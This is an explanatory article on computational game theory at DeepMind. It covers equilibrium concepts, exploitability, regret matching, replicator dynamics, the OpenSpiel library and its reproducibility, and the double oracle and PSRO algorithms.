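# Computational game theory at DeepMind: OpenSpiel, policy-space response oracles, α-Rank, DeepNash and Student of Games

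## Games, equilibria and how to measure distance from them

Computational game theory is the design of algorithms that work out how rational players would act in a game. A game is any situation in which each participant's result depends on what the others do, including auctions and negotiations as well as poker and chess. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a connected set of tools for this. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO, 2017) is a method that builds a population of strategies by training each new one against a mixture of the earlier ones. OpenSpiel (2019) is a software library of games and algorithms, and α-Rank (2019) is a way to rank agents when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. DeepNash (2022) learned the board game Stratego, in which each side hides the identity of its pieces. Student of Games, a preprint in 2021 and a journal article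 in 2023, plays chess, Go, poker and the detective game Scotland Yard with a single algorithm. These tools share a small set of terms, most of which were in use long before 2017.

### Policies, information and equilibrium

A policy, or strategy, gives the probability of each action in each situation a player can face. In a perfect-information game such as chess, both players know everything that has happened. In an imperfect-information game such as poker, they do not, so a policy assigns action probabilities to each information state, which is the set of all histories of play that a player cannot tell apart when choosing an action. For example, a poker player who holds two queens is in one information state that contains a separate history for every hand the opponent might have, and the policy must give the same action probabilities for all of them.

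Games with simultaneous moves fit the same scheme. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) describes rock-paper-scissors as a game in which the first player writes a choice on paper and lays it face down before the second player chooses. The second player then has one information state containing three histories.

Optimal play can require randomness when a game has hidden information. Chess has a deterministic optimal policy. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows a player's deterministic policy can win every game, while a policy that picks each action with probability one third averages zero against any opponent.

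A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so that with two players one side's gain is the other's loss. A game without that restriction is general-sum. Write $u_i(\pi)$ for the average payoff of player $i$ when the players use the policies $\pi$, and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except $i$. A best response is a policy that earns player $i$ the most possible against a given, fixed $\pi_{-i}$. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so that nobody gains by changing only their own:

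$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) \ge u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'.$$

John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one, provided that players may randomise.

### Why equilibrium play is safe for two players in a zero-sum game

Equilibrium is defined by stability, but in a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium policy also maximises a player's worst-case payoff, which makes it useful against an unknown opponent. Suppose player 1 earns $v$ in some equilibrium. Player 2's policy is a best response, and whatever player 2 gains player 1 loses, so player 1's policy earns at least $v$ against any opponent. If another policy guaranteed player 1 more than $v$, it would also earn more than $v$ against player 2's equilibrium policy. Player 1 would then gain by switching, so the original pair would not have been an equilibrium.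 Martin Schmid, first author of the Student of Games paper, gives this argument in his thesis, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), and shows that it holds with or without hidden information. The number $v$ is called the value of the game. If two players swap seats between games, the one with an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average.

A game may have many equilibria, but here it makes no difference which one a player computes. The proof in *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) is short. Let $f(x,y)$ be player 1's payoff, and let $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$ both be equilibria. Then

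$$f(x_1,y_1) \le f(x_1,y_2) \le f(x_2,y_2) \le f(x_2,y_1) \le f(x_1,y_1).$$

The first and third steps hold because player 2 cannot lower player 1's payoff by leaving an equilibrium, and the second and fourth hold because player 1 cannot raise it. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal, and the pairs $(x_1,y_2)$ and $(x_2,y_1)$ are equilibria too. Two players who solve the game separately and find different equilibria will therefore still play an equilibrium against each other. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that an equilibrium of the game can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

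An equilibrium policy is safe, but it may not exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the uniform policy earns zero on average against someone who always plays rock. This matters less in large games, because human players deviate from equilibrium in ways that lower their payoffs, and equilibrium agents often beat people without trying to exploit them, as *Securing Equal Share* (2024) points out.

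### What fails with more players or general-sum payoffs

Both properties depend on the two-player zero-sum setting, and both fail in a small game known as Chicken. Two drivers reach a crossroads, and each can stop or go. A driver who stops gets 0 whatever the other does. A driver who goes gets 1 if the other stops, but if both go they crash and each gets −100. Schmid lists the game's three equilibria: the first driver goes and the second stops, the reverse, and a mixed one in which each goes with probability 1/101.

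In the equilibrium where the first driver goes, that driver's policy has a worst case of −100, although stopping would guarantee 0, so equilibrium play no longer maximises the worst case. The mixed equilibrium doesn't either, since a driver who uses it against someone who always goes loses about 0.99 a game on average. The equilibria are not interchangeable either. If each driver plays their part in the equilibrium that favours them, both go and they crash, which is not an equilibrium outcome. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem.

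The guarantee does not extend to zero-sum games with three players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) adds a dummy third player who makes no choices and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. Chicken then becomes a three-player zero-sum game in which the dummy receives 200 from a crash, and the drivers face the same problem as before. Finding an equilibrium also becomes harder. The problem is PPAD-complete in general, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

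Equilibrium policies may still play well at a six-player table, but the reason to expect them to no longer applies. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) restrict their work in *Student of Games* to two-player zero-sum games. They call the guarantee "less meaningful" outside that setting and say it is unclear how effective such policies would be there.

### NashConv and exploitability

Learning algorithms rarely land exactly on an equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of how far away they are. The usual one asks how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay put, and adds up the answers:

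$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \Big( \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) \Big).$$

NashConv is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In two-player zero-sum games, exploitability is half of NashConv. It measures how much less a player earns against an opponent who plays a best response than at equilibrium, averaged over the two seats.

Take rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Player 1 picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Against this policy the three actions earn

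- rock: $\tfrac12(0) + \tfrac14(-1) + \tfrac14(1) = 0$
- paper: $\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac14(0) + \tfrac14(-1) = 0.25$
- scissors: $\tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac14(1) + \tfrac14(0) = -0.25$

If player 1 uses the rock-heavy policy and player 2 plays uniformly at random, both average 0. Player 2 could gain 0.25 by always playing paper, while player 1 can gain nothing, because every policy earns 0 against a uniform opponent. NashConv is therefore 0.25 and exploitability is 0.125. If both players used the rock-heavy policy, each could gain 0.25, so NashConv and exploitability would double.

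*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017), which introduced PSRO, uses "exploitability" for the undivided two-player sum. The OpenSpiel paper divides that sum by the number of players, so its figure for the same two-player case is half as large.

Exploitability doesn't measure how well a policy does against ordinary opponents. Schmid compares a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line with a program that always resigns. Both lose to a best response, so they are equally exploitable. Exploitability is also hard to compute exactly in large games. With the opponent's policy fixed, finding a best response is a single-player problem, but an exact answer requires going through the whole game tree. That is easy in Leduc poker, a toy version with a six-card deck, which has 1,398 information states by the count in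 *Search in Imperfect Information Games*. No-limit Texas hold'em has about $6 \times 10^{161}$. For games of that size, researchers train an opponent to exploit the policy and report how much it wins. The trained opponent may be worse than a true best response, so the result is only a lower bound on exploitability.

### Regret and regret matching

Regret gives a way to reduce NashConv without ever computing an equilibrium directly. It is how much more a player would have earned with the best fixed alternative, in hindsight. Suppose that in round $t$ a player uses policy $\pi^t$ and then learns the payoff $x^t(a)$ that each action $a$ would have earned. The regret for action $a$ after $T$ rounds is

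$$R^T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( x^t(a) - \sum_{b}\pi^t(b)\,x^t(b) \Big),$$

and the player's overall regret is the largest of these. Regret matching turns the table of regrets into the next policy. It sets negative regrets to zero and plays each action in proportion to what remains:

$$\pi^{T+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R^T(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R^T(b),0)},$$

or uniformly if no regret is positive.

Two rounds of rock-paper-scissors illustrate regret matching. The player starts with a uniform policy and the opponent plays rock. Rock would have earned 0, paper 1 and scissors −1. The uniform policy earns 0 on average, so these payoffs are also the regrets. Only paper's regret is positive, so the next policy is pure paper. The opponent now plays scissors, and the player loses 1. Rock would have earned 2 more and scissors 1 more. The total regrets are now 2 for rock, 1 for paper and 0 for scissors, so the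 third policy plays rock two thirds of the time and paper one third.

With payoffs between 0 and 1, regret matching keeps total regret over $T$ rounds below $\sqrt{|A|\,T}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, whatever the opponent does. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero. When two such learners play each other in a zero-sum game, their average regrets add up to the NashConv of their average policies. This is because a fixed action earns as much per round, on average, as it would against the average of the opponent's policies. Player 1's average regret is thus the value of a best response to player 2's average policy, minus what player 1 actually earned, and the same holds for player 2 with the roles reversed. The actual earnings sum to zero, so they cancel when the two regrets are added. In rock-paper-scissors, where payoffs span 2 instead of 1, the bound puts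 NashConv below 0.07 after 10,000 rounds, and halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the algorithm behind much of the progress in computer poker, extends this to games with many moves by reducing regret separately at every information state. The average must weight each policy's action probabilities at a position by how often that policy reaches it. In an example from Schmid, one policy reaches a certain position with probability 0.64 and another with probability 0.04. An even mixture of the two should reach it with probability 0.34, but averaging the action probabilities at each position without these weights gives 0.25.

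### Replicator dynamics, and why naive learning goes in circles

The guarantee just described covers the average policy and leaves open what the current policy does. Replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary game theory, makes the difference visible. Under it, strategies that do better than average grow in share. For two players with payoff tables $A$ and $B$ and mixed policies $x$ and $y$, the shares of action $k$ change as

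$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_k\big[(Ay)_k - x^{\top}Ay\big], \qquad \frac{dy_k}{dt} = y_k\big[(x^{\top}B)_k - x^{\top}By\big].$$

The bracket is the action's payoff minus the player's current average payoff. This is a fair model of a naive learner, which does more of whatever is currently working.

In matching pennies each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match, and player 2 wins 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. Now let $x$ and $y$ stand for the two players' probabilities of heads. The equations reduce to

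$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -2y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

The quantity $H = x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ never changes, because the rate of change of $\log H$ is $2(1-2x)(2y-1) - 2(1-2y)(2x-1)$ and the two terms are equal. $H$ reaches its maximum, 1/16, at the equilibrium. Learners who start anywhere else have a smaller $H$, so they cannot reach the equilibrium.

Instead, the learners circle the equilibrium. Suppose they start at $x=0.8$, $y=0.5$, where $H=0.04$. Player 1 is showing too many heads, so player 2 moves towards tails. That makes tails attractive to player 1, and the pair passes through $(0.5, 0.2)$ to $(0.2, 0.5)$. Player 2 now does better with heads, player 1 follows, and the loop closes through $(0.5, 0.8)$. NashConv in this game is $|2x-1| + |2y-1|$, which varies between 0.6 and about 0.89 on every lap and never falls below 0.6. But the average policy over a full lap is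 exactly one half for each player. A computer has to move in finite steps, and each step follows the tangent to the loop and ends slightly outside it, so the learners drift away from equilibrium.

*From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) proves for zero-sum evolutionary games that replicator dynamics returns arbitrarily close to almost every starting point, infinitely often, if and only if the game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy, as matching pennies does. Otherwise, strategies that no equilibrium uses die out. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) extends the recurrence result to sequential games with hidden information and to a wider family of learning rules that includes replicator dynamics.

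A learner that jumps straight to a best response does worse, because even its average strategy can be far from equilibrium. Schmid gives a zero-sum game in which the row player receives 1 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B, and −2 if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses A two thirds of the time. If each player instead plays a best response to the other's last move, with the row player starting at A and the column player at B, the row player cycles through A, B, B, A and the column player through B, B, A, A. Each therefore plays A half the time on average, and the NashConv of those average strategies is 1.5.

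Averaging over time makes learners that update their policies gradually converge, but it is awkward in the games that DeepMind's researchers wanted to play. Stratego is far too large for a table with a row for every information state, so the policy has to be a neural network, and Perolat and colleagues note that neural networks are inherently difficult to average over time. The two remaining options are to keep a population of past policies and mix them, or to change the learning rule so that the current policy itself converges.

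## OpenSpiel: a common library of games and algorithms

To compare new methods of either kind, researchers need a shared set of games, an agreed way to compute the distance from equilibrium, and working versions of the older algorithms. DeepMind released OpenSpiel in August 2019 to provide these. In the OpenSpiel paper, Lanctot and colleagues hoped it would do for learning in games what the Arcade Learning Environment had done for reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error from rewards. That environment gave many video games a common interface, so any single-agent method could run on all of them.

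### How the library represents a game

OpenSpiel treats a game as a tree that starts at the first move and branches at every choice. The formal definition has these parts:

- a finite set of players, plus a special player called chance
- a finite set of actions, of which only some are legal at any given point
- the histories, each of which is the full sequence of actions since the start, including those of chance
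- the terminal histories, at which the game is over
- a payoff for each player at every terminal history
- a function $\tau$ that gives the player who acts at each history
- a grouping of the histories into information states.

An information state contains a single history in chess and usually several in poker. Dealing a card or rolling a die is an action by the chance player, whose policy is fixed and known, so an algorithm can get the exact probability of each outcome.

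For games such as rock-paper-scissors, OpenSpiel has another special player, the simultaneous-move player. When $\tau$ returns this player, everyone chooses at once, and the next history includes their choices as a single joint action. A library function converts such a game into an equivalent turn-based game with hidden moves. Lanctot and colleagues keep both forms because dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a game and solves each position once, can sometimes solve simultaneous-move games but not hidden-information games in general. Some algorithms, including OpenSpiel's fictitious play, accept only the turn-based form, so users have to convert one-shot games first.

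An information state in these games normally has perfect recall, meaning it preserves everything the player has seen and done. The convergence guarantees of the exact algorithms depend on this. OpenSpiel also provides a smaller view called an observation, which may leave out the past. In poker, an observation could include the player's card and the chips in the pot but not the order of the bets.

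### One hand of Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is about the smallest game in which bluffing makes sense. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king, which OpenSpiel numbers 0, 1 and 2. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. A player can then pass (action 0) or bet one more chip (action 1). Passing after an opponent's bet means folding, and betting after it means calling. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

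In Python, `pyspiel.load_game("kuhn_poker")` returns a Game object, which holds facts about the rules such as the number of players and the largest possible win. A State object represents one point in one hand. In one possible hand, the first player gets the queen and passes, the second player bets with the jack as a bluff, and the first player calls.

| Point in the hand | Call | What it returns |
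|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | `game.new_initial_state()` | a State at the root of the tree, with no cards dealt |
| | `state.current_player()` | −1, the number of the chance player |
| | `state.chance_outcomes()` | (0, 1/3), (1, 1/3), (2, 1/3) |
| First player has the queen | `state.chance_outcomes()` | (0, 1/2), (2, 1/2) |
| Second player has the jack | `state.current_player()` | 0, the number of the first player |
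| | `state.legal_actions()` | 0 and 1, pass and bet |
| | `state.information_state_string()` | "1", a queen and no moves yet |
| First player has passed | `state.information_state_string()` | "0p", a jack and one pass |
| Second player has bet | `state.information_state_string()` | "1pb", a queen, a pass and a bet |
| First player has called | `state.is_terminal()` | True |
| | `state.returns()` | 2 for the first player, −2 for the second |

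A program advances the game by calling `state.apply_action(action)`, which changes the State in place and returns nothing. Algorithms that explore several branches use `state.child(action)`, which returns a new State and leaves the original unchanged. The sample program in OpenSpiel's *open_spiel Documentation* (2026) always takes the first legal action, which in Kuhn poker is to pass, so the higher card wins one chip in every hand.

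When the first player must decide whether to call, the string "1pb" stands for two histories, one in which the opponent has the jack and one in which they have the king. Kuhn poker has only 12 information states and 58 histories, so OpenSpiel can compute NashConv exactly by going through the whole tree.

For example, suppose both players pass or bet with equal probability at every turn. The first player then earns 1/8 of a chip per hand on average. Against this opponent, the first player should call with the queen at "1pb", since calling wins or loses 2 with equal probability while folding loses 1. Making the same comparison at every other information state gives the first player's best response, which earns 1.5 with the king, 0.5 with the queen and −0.5 with the jack. That averages 1/2, a gain of 3/8. The second player's best response earns 5/12 on average, compared with −1/8 for random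 play, a gain of 13/24. NashConv is the sum of the two gains, 11/12, and exploitability is half of that, about 0.46 chips per hand.

### Readable code and its price

Lanctot and colleagues' first priority was to keep OpenSpiel simple, and their second was to keep its dependencies on other software light. They wrote the games in C++ because even basic algorithms may need its speed and memory efficiency. They used pybind11 to make the same functions available in Python, where most of the machine-learning code is written. The function names are the same in C++ and Python except for capitalization, so researchers can move code between the two languages with little rewriting.

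The two layers create extra work. Developers who change the C++ code have to rebuild the library, and reaching a game's internals from Python takes several steps. To set the private cards in Leduc poker, for example, a developer has to write the function in C++, write code that exposes it to Python, and add a test. Developers can now avoid the rebuild by writing whole games in Python.

The developers avoid outside software packages where they can, because a new version of a package can break the code that relies on it. The default build, for instance, leaves out the cooperative card game Hanabi, which depends on a separate program. Learning algorithms that use neural networks need a large framework, though, and in 2019 most of them used Google's TensorFlow. The developers marked the TensorFlow algorithms as unmaintained in release 1.6 in May 2025, according to the release notes on SourceForge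 (2025).

Readable reference code is also slower than code built for performance. OpenSpiel has two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself. The Python version evaluates positions one at a time on an ordinary processor. The C++ version groups them into batches and can use graphics processors, so it trains much faster. Even so, OpenSpiel's AlphaZero can handle games such as Connect Four but "is not designed to scale to superhuman performance in Go or Chess," according to its developers.

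A drawback of using one interface for every game is that each action is a whole number between 0 and some maximum, with nothing to show that two actions are related. If two moves of the same piece are numbered 112 and 907, a learning algorithm has to discover the connection from experience. The developers' list of wanted improvements includes support for actions made of several parts.

Newer simulators run the games on graphics processors. Pgx (2023), for example, is a set of board games written with JAX, a Google library that compiles array operations for such hardware. An OpenSpiel State represents one position, which the program advances one call at a time, whereas a simulator like Pgx stores thousands of positions in one array and advances them together on the same chip that trains the neural network. This suits algorithms that learn from very large numbers of sampled games. But programmers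 have to write each game's rules as operations on fixed-size arrays, which is awkward for algorithms that visit every branch of a tree. OpenSpiel remains the more natural choice for computing exact equilibria and best responses in small games, and for testing a new idea before making it fast.

### Contents, releases and upkeep

The OpenSpiel paper listed 33 games and 26 algorithms in October 2019. OpenSpiel's *Available algorithms* had 61 entries in September 2025, and its *Available games* had 75 in June 2026. The list of games is incomplete. It omits shogi, Chinese chess and the board game TwixT, which are listed as available in Gambit, an independent game theory package that can load OpenSpiel's games.

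| Type of algorithm | October 2019 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 | 5 |
| Optimisation, such as linear programming | 2 | 9 |
| Tabular, with an entry for every state | 7 | 18 |
| Single-agent reinforcement learning | 3 | 5 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 10 | 20 |
| Evaluation and visualisation | 2 | 4 |

Much of the library's growth has been outside two-player zero-sum games. The newer games include bargaining, card games for three or four players such as skat and hearts, and mean-field games, which have so many players that each responds only to the distribution of the others. Seven of the 61 algorithms are for mean-field games. The developers mark about half of the algorithms as thoroughly tested and nearly all the rest as lightly tested. They warn of known problems with one, neural replicator dynamics (NeuRD). Two of the games, Quoridor and a chess variant with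 hidden pieces, also have known faults.

The first numbered release, 0.1.0, gave existing users a stable version before changes that might disrupt their work. It also added AlphaZero and a Julia interface, according to the release notes reproduced in Safety's *Open-spiel*. Version 1.0.0 was the first major stable release, and Python users could install it without compiling anything. In June 2026, the *Open spiel* page on GitPedia, a third-party repository tracker, listed 1.6.15, released on 22 May 2026, as the latest version.

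Google DeepMind still hosts OpenSpiel, whose documentation names 31 contributors, including Marc Lanctot, first author of the OpenSpiel and PSRO papers. The developers list maintenance as their top priority. They aim to respond to bug reports several times a week and to merge accepted contributions at least every two weeks, but they do not promise to build large new features.

OpenSpiel's maintainers have also removed code, including an early Swift version, and nobody maintains the Go and Rust interfaces. Release 1.6 removed regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), the learning method behind DeepNash, although the project's list of algorithms still included it that September. Running DeepMind's shared version of R-NaD now requires an older release.

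### Whether the algorithms reproduce their papers

OpenSpiel's implementations are only useful as baselines if they perform as well as the originals. Walton and Lisy (2021), at the Czech Technical University, tested this on release 0.2.0 in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*. The default settings were mostly meant for Kuhn poker, while many of the original papers report results on larger games, so they took settings from the papers where they could and searched for better ones where those did not work. They compared exploitability curves, and read the published values off the figures when a paper gave no table.

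| Algorithm | How it works | Result against the published curve |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | reduces regret at every information state | matched with default settings |
| Extensive-form fictitious play | best response to the opponent's average policy | matched with default settings |
| Regression CFR | estimates regrets in place of storing them | better than the original after tuning |
| Deep CFR | uses neural networks for regrets and for the average policy | slightly better |
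| Exploitability descent | improves a policy in small steps against a best response | matched in Kuhn poker; the neural version failed in larger games |
| Neural fictitious self-play | fictitious play with neural networks | close match in Leduc poker |
| PSRO | trains a population of policies | close, but not for every meta-strategy solver |
| Three policy-gradient methods | make actions that did better than expected more likely | similar final exploitability in Kuhn poker, different learning curves |
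| NeuRD | replicator dynamics with a neural network | close, slightly worse than the original |

The two tabular algorithms worked without problems, but difficulties arose with neural networks, most clearly in exploitability descent. Its tabular version converged as expected in Leduc poker and in Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, but its neural version was erratic and sometimes did not improve at all. Walton and Lisy suspected that the network needed several training steps for each new best response, and left that change for later work.

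Other results depended on settings that a user could easily overlook. Regression CFR roughly reproduced the OpenSpiel paper's curve with the default settings, but it needed a learning rate of 0.001 to beat the original method. The policy-gradient methods depended heavily on how often the critic, the network that estimates how good each action is, trained between policy updates. NeuRD did poorly in Leduc poker with the settings in OpenSpiel's examples and improved substantially after a search for better ones. The report is also inconsistent about the starting exploration rate for neural fictitious self-play, which is 0.6 in the text but 0.06 in the appendix, and only 0.06 was among the values searched.

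For neural fictitious self-play, Walton and Lisy tried to match a later paper's results because they were better than the OpenSpiel paper's baseline. Lanctot and colleagues had reported that the best single run of that algorithm or of any policy-gradient method reached an exploitability of about 0.2 in Leduc poker. A new method may beat a baseline like this only because the baseline's settings were poor, so a comparison with OpenSpiel's defaults is weak evidence unless the researchers also tuned the baseline. A close match found after a long search over settings is weaker evidence of a faithful reproduction than a match at the published settings, since the search can compensate for differences in the code. All of these tests used small games, where exact exploitability can be computed quickly.

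### What a shared library changed

OpenSpiel made results easier to compare. Some of the original papers reported exploitability and others NashConv, sometimes in a unit specific to poker, so Walton and Lisy had to convert the results before comparing them. Researchers who use OpenSpiel's function for either measure all use the same definition of it. They can also check a new game or algorithm by running CFR first, as Walton and Lisy recommend, because CFR behaves predictably.

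Researchers outside DeepMind also use OpenSpiel. Gambit users can load an OpenSpiel game with a single function, as Gambit's *Catalog of games* explains, and other groups have used OpenSpiel's games to build tests for language models. The library also includes algorithms developed elsewhere, such as LOLA, in which a learner takes account of how its opponent will learn. By GitPedia's count in June 2026, about 5,300 GitHub users had bookmarked the project and 1,144 had made their own copies to modify, though these figures measure interest better than research use.

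The shared code covers much less of DeepMind's large-scale work. OpenSpiel does not include Stratego, Scotland Yard or the Student of Games algorithm, and R-NaD has been removed. Outside researchers can therefore use the current release to study the ideas behind DeepNash and Student of Games on small games, but not to rebuild either agent. PSRO is still included, and the developers class it as thoroughly tested.

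## Policy-space response oracles: building a population of strategies

PSRO keeps a population of past policies and trains each new one against a mixture of them. Lanctot and colleagues designed it to fix a problem with independent reinforcement learning, the simplest way of training several agents at once, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. Agents trained this way can become very good at playing with each other and still be bad at playing with anyone else.

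### Overfitting to a training partner

To measure the problem, Lanctot and colleagues ran the same training experiment several times and changed only the random seed. Each run produced a pair of policies, one per player. They then paired player 1 from every run with player 2 from every run, played 100 episodes per pairing, and entered the average total reward of the two players in a square table, the joint-policy correlation matrix. Pairs that learned together are on the diagonal, and strangers fill the other cells. If $\bar D$ is the average of the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average of everything else, the proportional loss from playing with a stranger is

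$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

The main test was laser tag in a small grid world. Each player sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. A player who hits the opponent twice with a light beam scores 1 point and sends the opponent back to a starting position. Players lose no points when hit, so the game is general-sum and both can score well in the same episode.

| Map | Independent: own partner | Independent: stranger | Loss | PSRO: own partner | PSRO: stranger | Loss |
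|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |

When paired with agents they had not trained with, independent learners lost about a third of their reward on the smallest map, where they could see almost everything, and nearly three quarters on the largest. The PSRO agents, which used a parallel form of the method, lost far less. Their advantage was almost entirely in play with unfamiliar partners, since the independent learners did slightly better with their own partners on two of the three maps. For the middle map, the published averages give losses of 60.7% for the independent learners and 13.1% for the PSRO agents, which do not match the published losses, but the conclusion is the same with either pair.

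The problem doesn't arise in every game. In *gathering*, where the players collect apples, and *pathfind*, where both have to reach a destination, independent learners scored only 0.3% and 2.2% less with partners they hadn't trained with. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these games need little coordination. PSRO had little to improve there, and PSRO pairs that trained together scored 5% less than independent learners in gathering and 17% less in pathfind.

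### Empirical games

PSRO represents the population with an empirical game, a payoff table whose rows and columns are whole policies. A row in an ordinary payoff table for rock-paper-scissors is a single action, but a row in an empirical game for poker could be a neural network that plays complete hands. Each entry is then the row network's average winnings over many simulated hands against the column network. The table stays small enough to solve even when the full game has far too many strategies to list.

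Researchers were building such tables long before deep reinforcement learning. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) say the earliest published example they could find is William Walsh's 2001 dissertation, in which he simulated bidding strategies in a supply-chain game and looked for equilibria among them. Wellman's group at the University of Michigan developed the approach over the next two decades and used it to study the entries in trading-agent competitions. Karl Tuyls is also an author of the PSRO paper.

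Their running example is an auction with three bidders and three items, sold one after another. A bidder's strategy is to bid a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next item is worth to them. They ran 10,000 simulations of each distinct combination of strategies. The table shows a bidder's average payoff when the other two use the same fraction as each other.

| Own fraction | Others bid 0.3 | Others bid 0.5 | Others bid 0.7 |
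|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51.5 | 36.9 | 28.0 |
| 0.5 | 44.2 | 36.8 | 29.9 |
| 0.7 | 28.9 | 25.6 | 22.0 |

If everyone bids 0.3, nobody gains by switching to 0.5 or 0.7, and this is the only equilibrium in which no bidder randomises. But the table includes only these three bids, and a bidder who could choose 0.2 might do better.

An empirical game can therefore be wrong because its entries are noisy or because it leaves out important strategies. More simulation fixes the noise. In another version of the auction, Wellman and colleagues found many false equilibria with 100 samples per combination, and these steadily disappeared as they took more samples. Missing strategies are harder to fix because somebody has to decide which one to add next.

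The order in which strategies are added matters. Consider a symmetric game with four strategies. If an analyst adds strategies 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn and solves the table each time, the most a player could gain by deviating from the solution rises from 3 to 4 to 5 before falling to 0. If the analyst instead starts with strategy 1 and adds the best response to the current solution, the first addition is strategy 4. Both players choosing 4 is an equilibrium of the full game, so the search ends after that one addition.

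### The double oracle algorithm

Always adding a best response is the idea behind the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent hides sensors in it. The robot's strategies are paths and the opponent's are sensor placements. The full payoff table has a row for every path, which is far too many to write down. But if the opponent's mixture of placements is known, finding the best path is an ordinary shortest-path problem. A procedure that finds a best response in this way is called an oracle, and the algorithm uses one for each player:

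1. Start with one arbitrary strategy for each player.
2. Solve the small game that contains only the strategies found so far, which gives a mixture for each player.
3. Find each player's best response to the other's mixture, searching the full game.
4. Add the two best responses to the small game and return to step 2. Stop if both were already in it.

The stopping rule works because each best response is chosen from all strategies in the full game. If neither player has a better reply to the small game's equilibrium, it is also an equilibrium of the full game. The algorithm eventually stops because the number of strategies is finite.

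The best responses also give an estimate of how close the algorithm is to equilibrium. The cost of the robot's best path against the current mixture of sensor placements is a lower bound on its equilibrium cost, and the cost of its current mixture of paths against the worst sensor placement is an upper bound. A user can stop the algorithm when the gap between the two is small enough.

On a 54 by 45 grid with 32 possible placements, double oracle took 15 rounds and 1.9 seconds, while solving the whole game as a linear program took 56.8 seconds. On a 135 by 113 grid with 92 placements, double oracle took 18.3 seconds and the linear program took 8,713, although the linear-program solver was short of memory. Double oracle was faster because it never considered most of the strategies, such as paths with loops, which are never best responses.

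In the worst case, double oracle has to add every strategy. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) uses a simple game to prove that this can take exponentially many rounds. Two players each pick a number, and the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. In equilibrium, both players choose the largest number. But the best response to 5 is 6, and the best response to 6 is 7, so double oracle adds one number at a time. If the players choose their numbers bit by bit, a game with 20 bits has only a few dozen positions but about a million numbers to add. The paper adds that the algorithm usually converges quickly in practice, within tens or hundreds of rounds even in very large games.

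### The PSRO loop

Double oracle needs exact best responses and exact payoffs, which are unavailable in large games with hidden information. In *Policy Space Response Oracles*, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe PSRO as a generalisation of double oracle in which the oracle can be approximate, the payoffs come from simulation, and the new policy can train against a mixture other than a Nash equilibrium. Most of these ideas already existed. In 2009, Julian Schvartzman and Wellman used reinforcement learning as an oracle to find trading strategies, and researchers in evolutionary computation had built archives of past strategies to stop populations from forgetting old skills. PSRO combined them in one algorithm and used deep neural networks for the policies.

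The population starts with a single policy per player, which chooses actions uniformly at random. Each round, or epoch, then goes as follows:

1. **Simulate.** Play the policies in the population against each other and enter the average payoffs in the empirical game.
2. **Solve.** Run a meta-strategy solver on the table to get a probability distribution $\sigma_i$ over each player's policies.
3. **Train.** For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning. Before every episode, draw the opponents' policies from their distributions and keep them unchanged until the episode ends.
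4. **Expand.** Add the new policies to the population and return to step 1.

The training step aims at a best response to the mixture:

$$\pi_i' \approx \arg\max_{\pi_i} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-i} \sim \sigma_{-i}}\big[u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})\big].$$

The opponents do not learn during this step, so the learner's environment stays the same, which removes the main difficulty of independent learning. Any single-agent reinforcement-learning algorithm can serve as the oracle. Lanctot and colleagues used Reactor, an algorithm that had done well on Atari video games.

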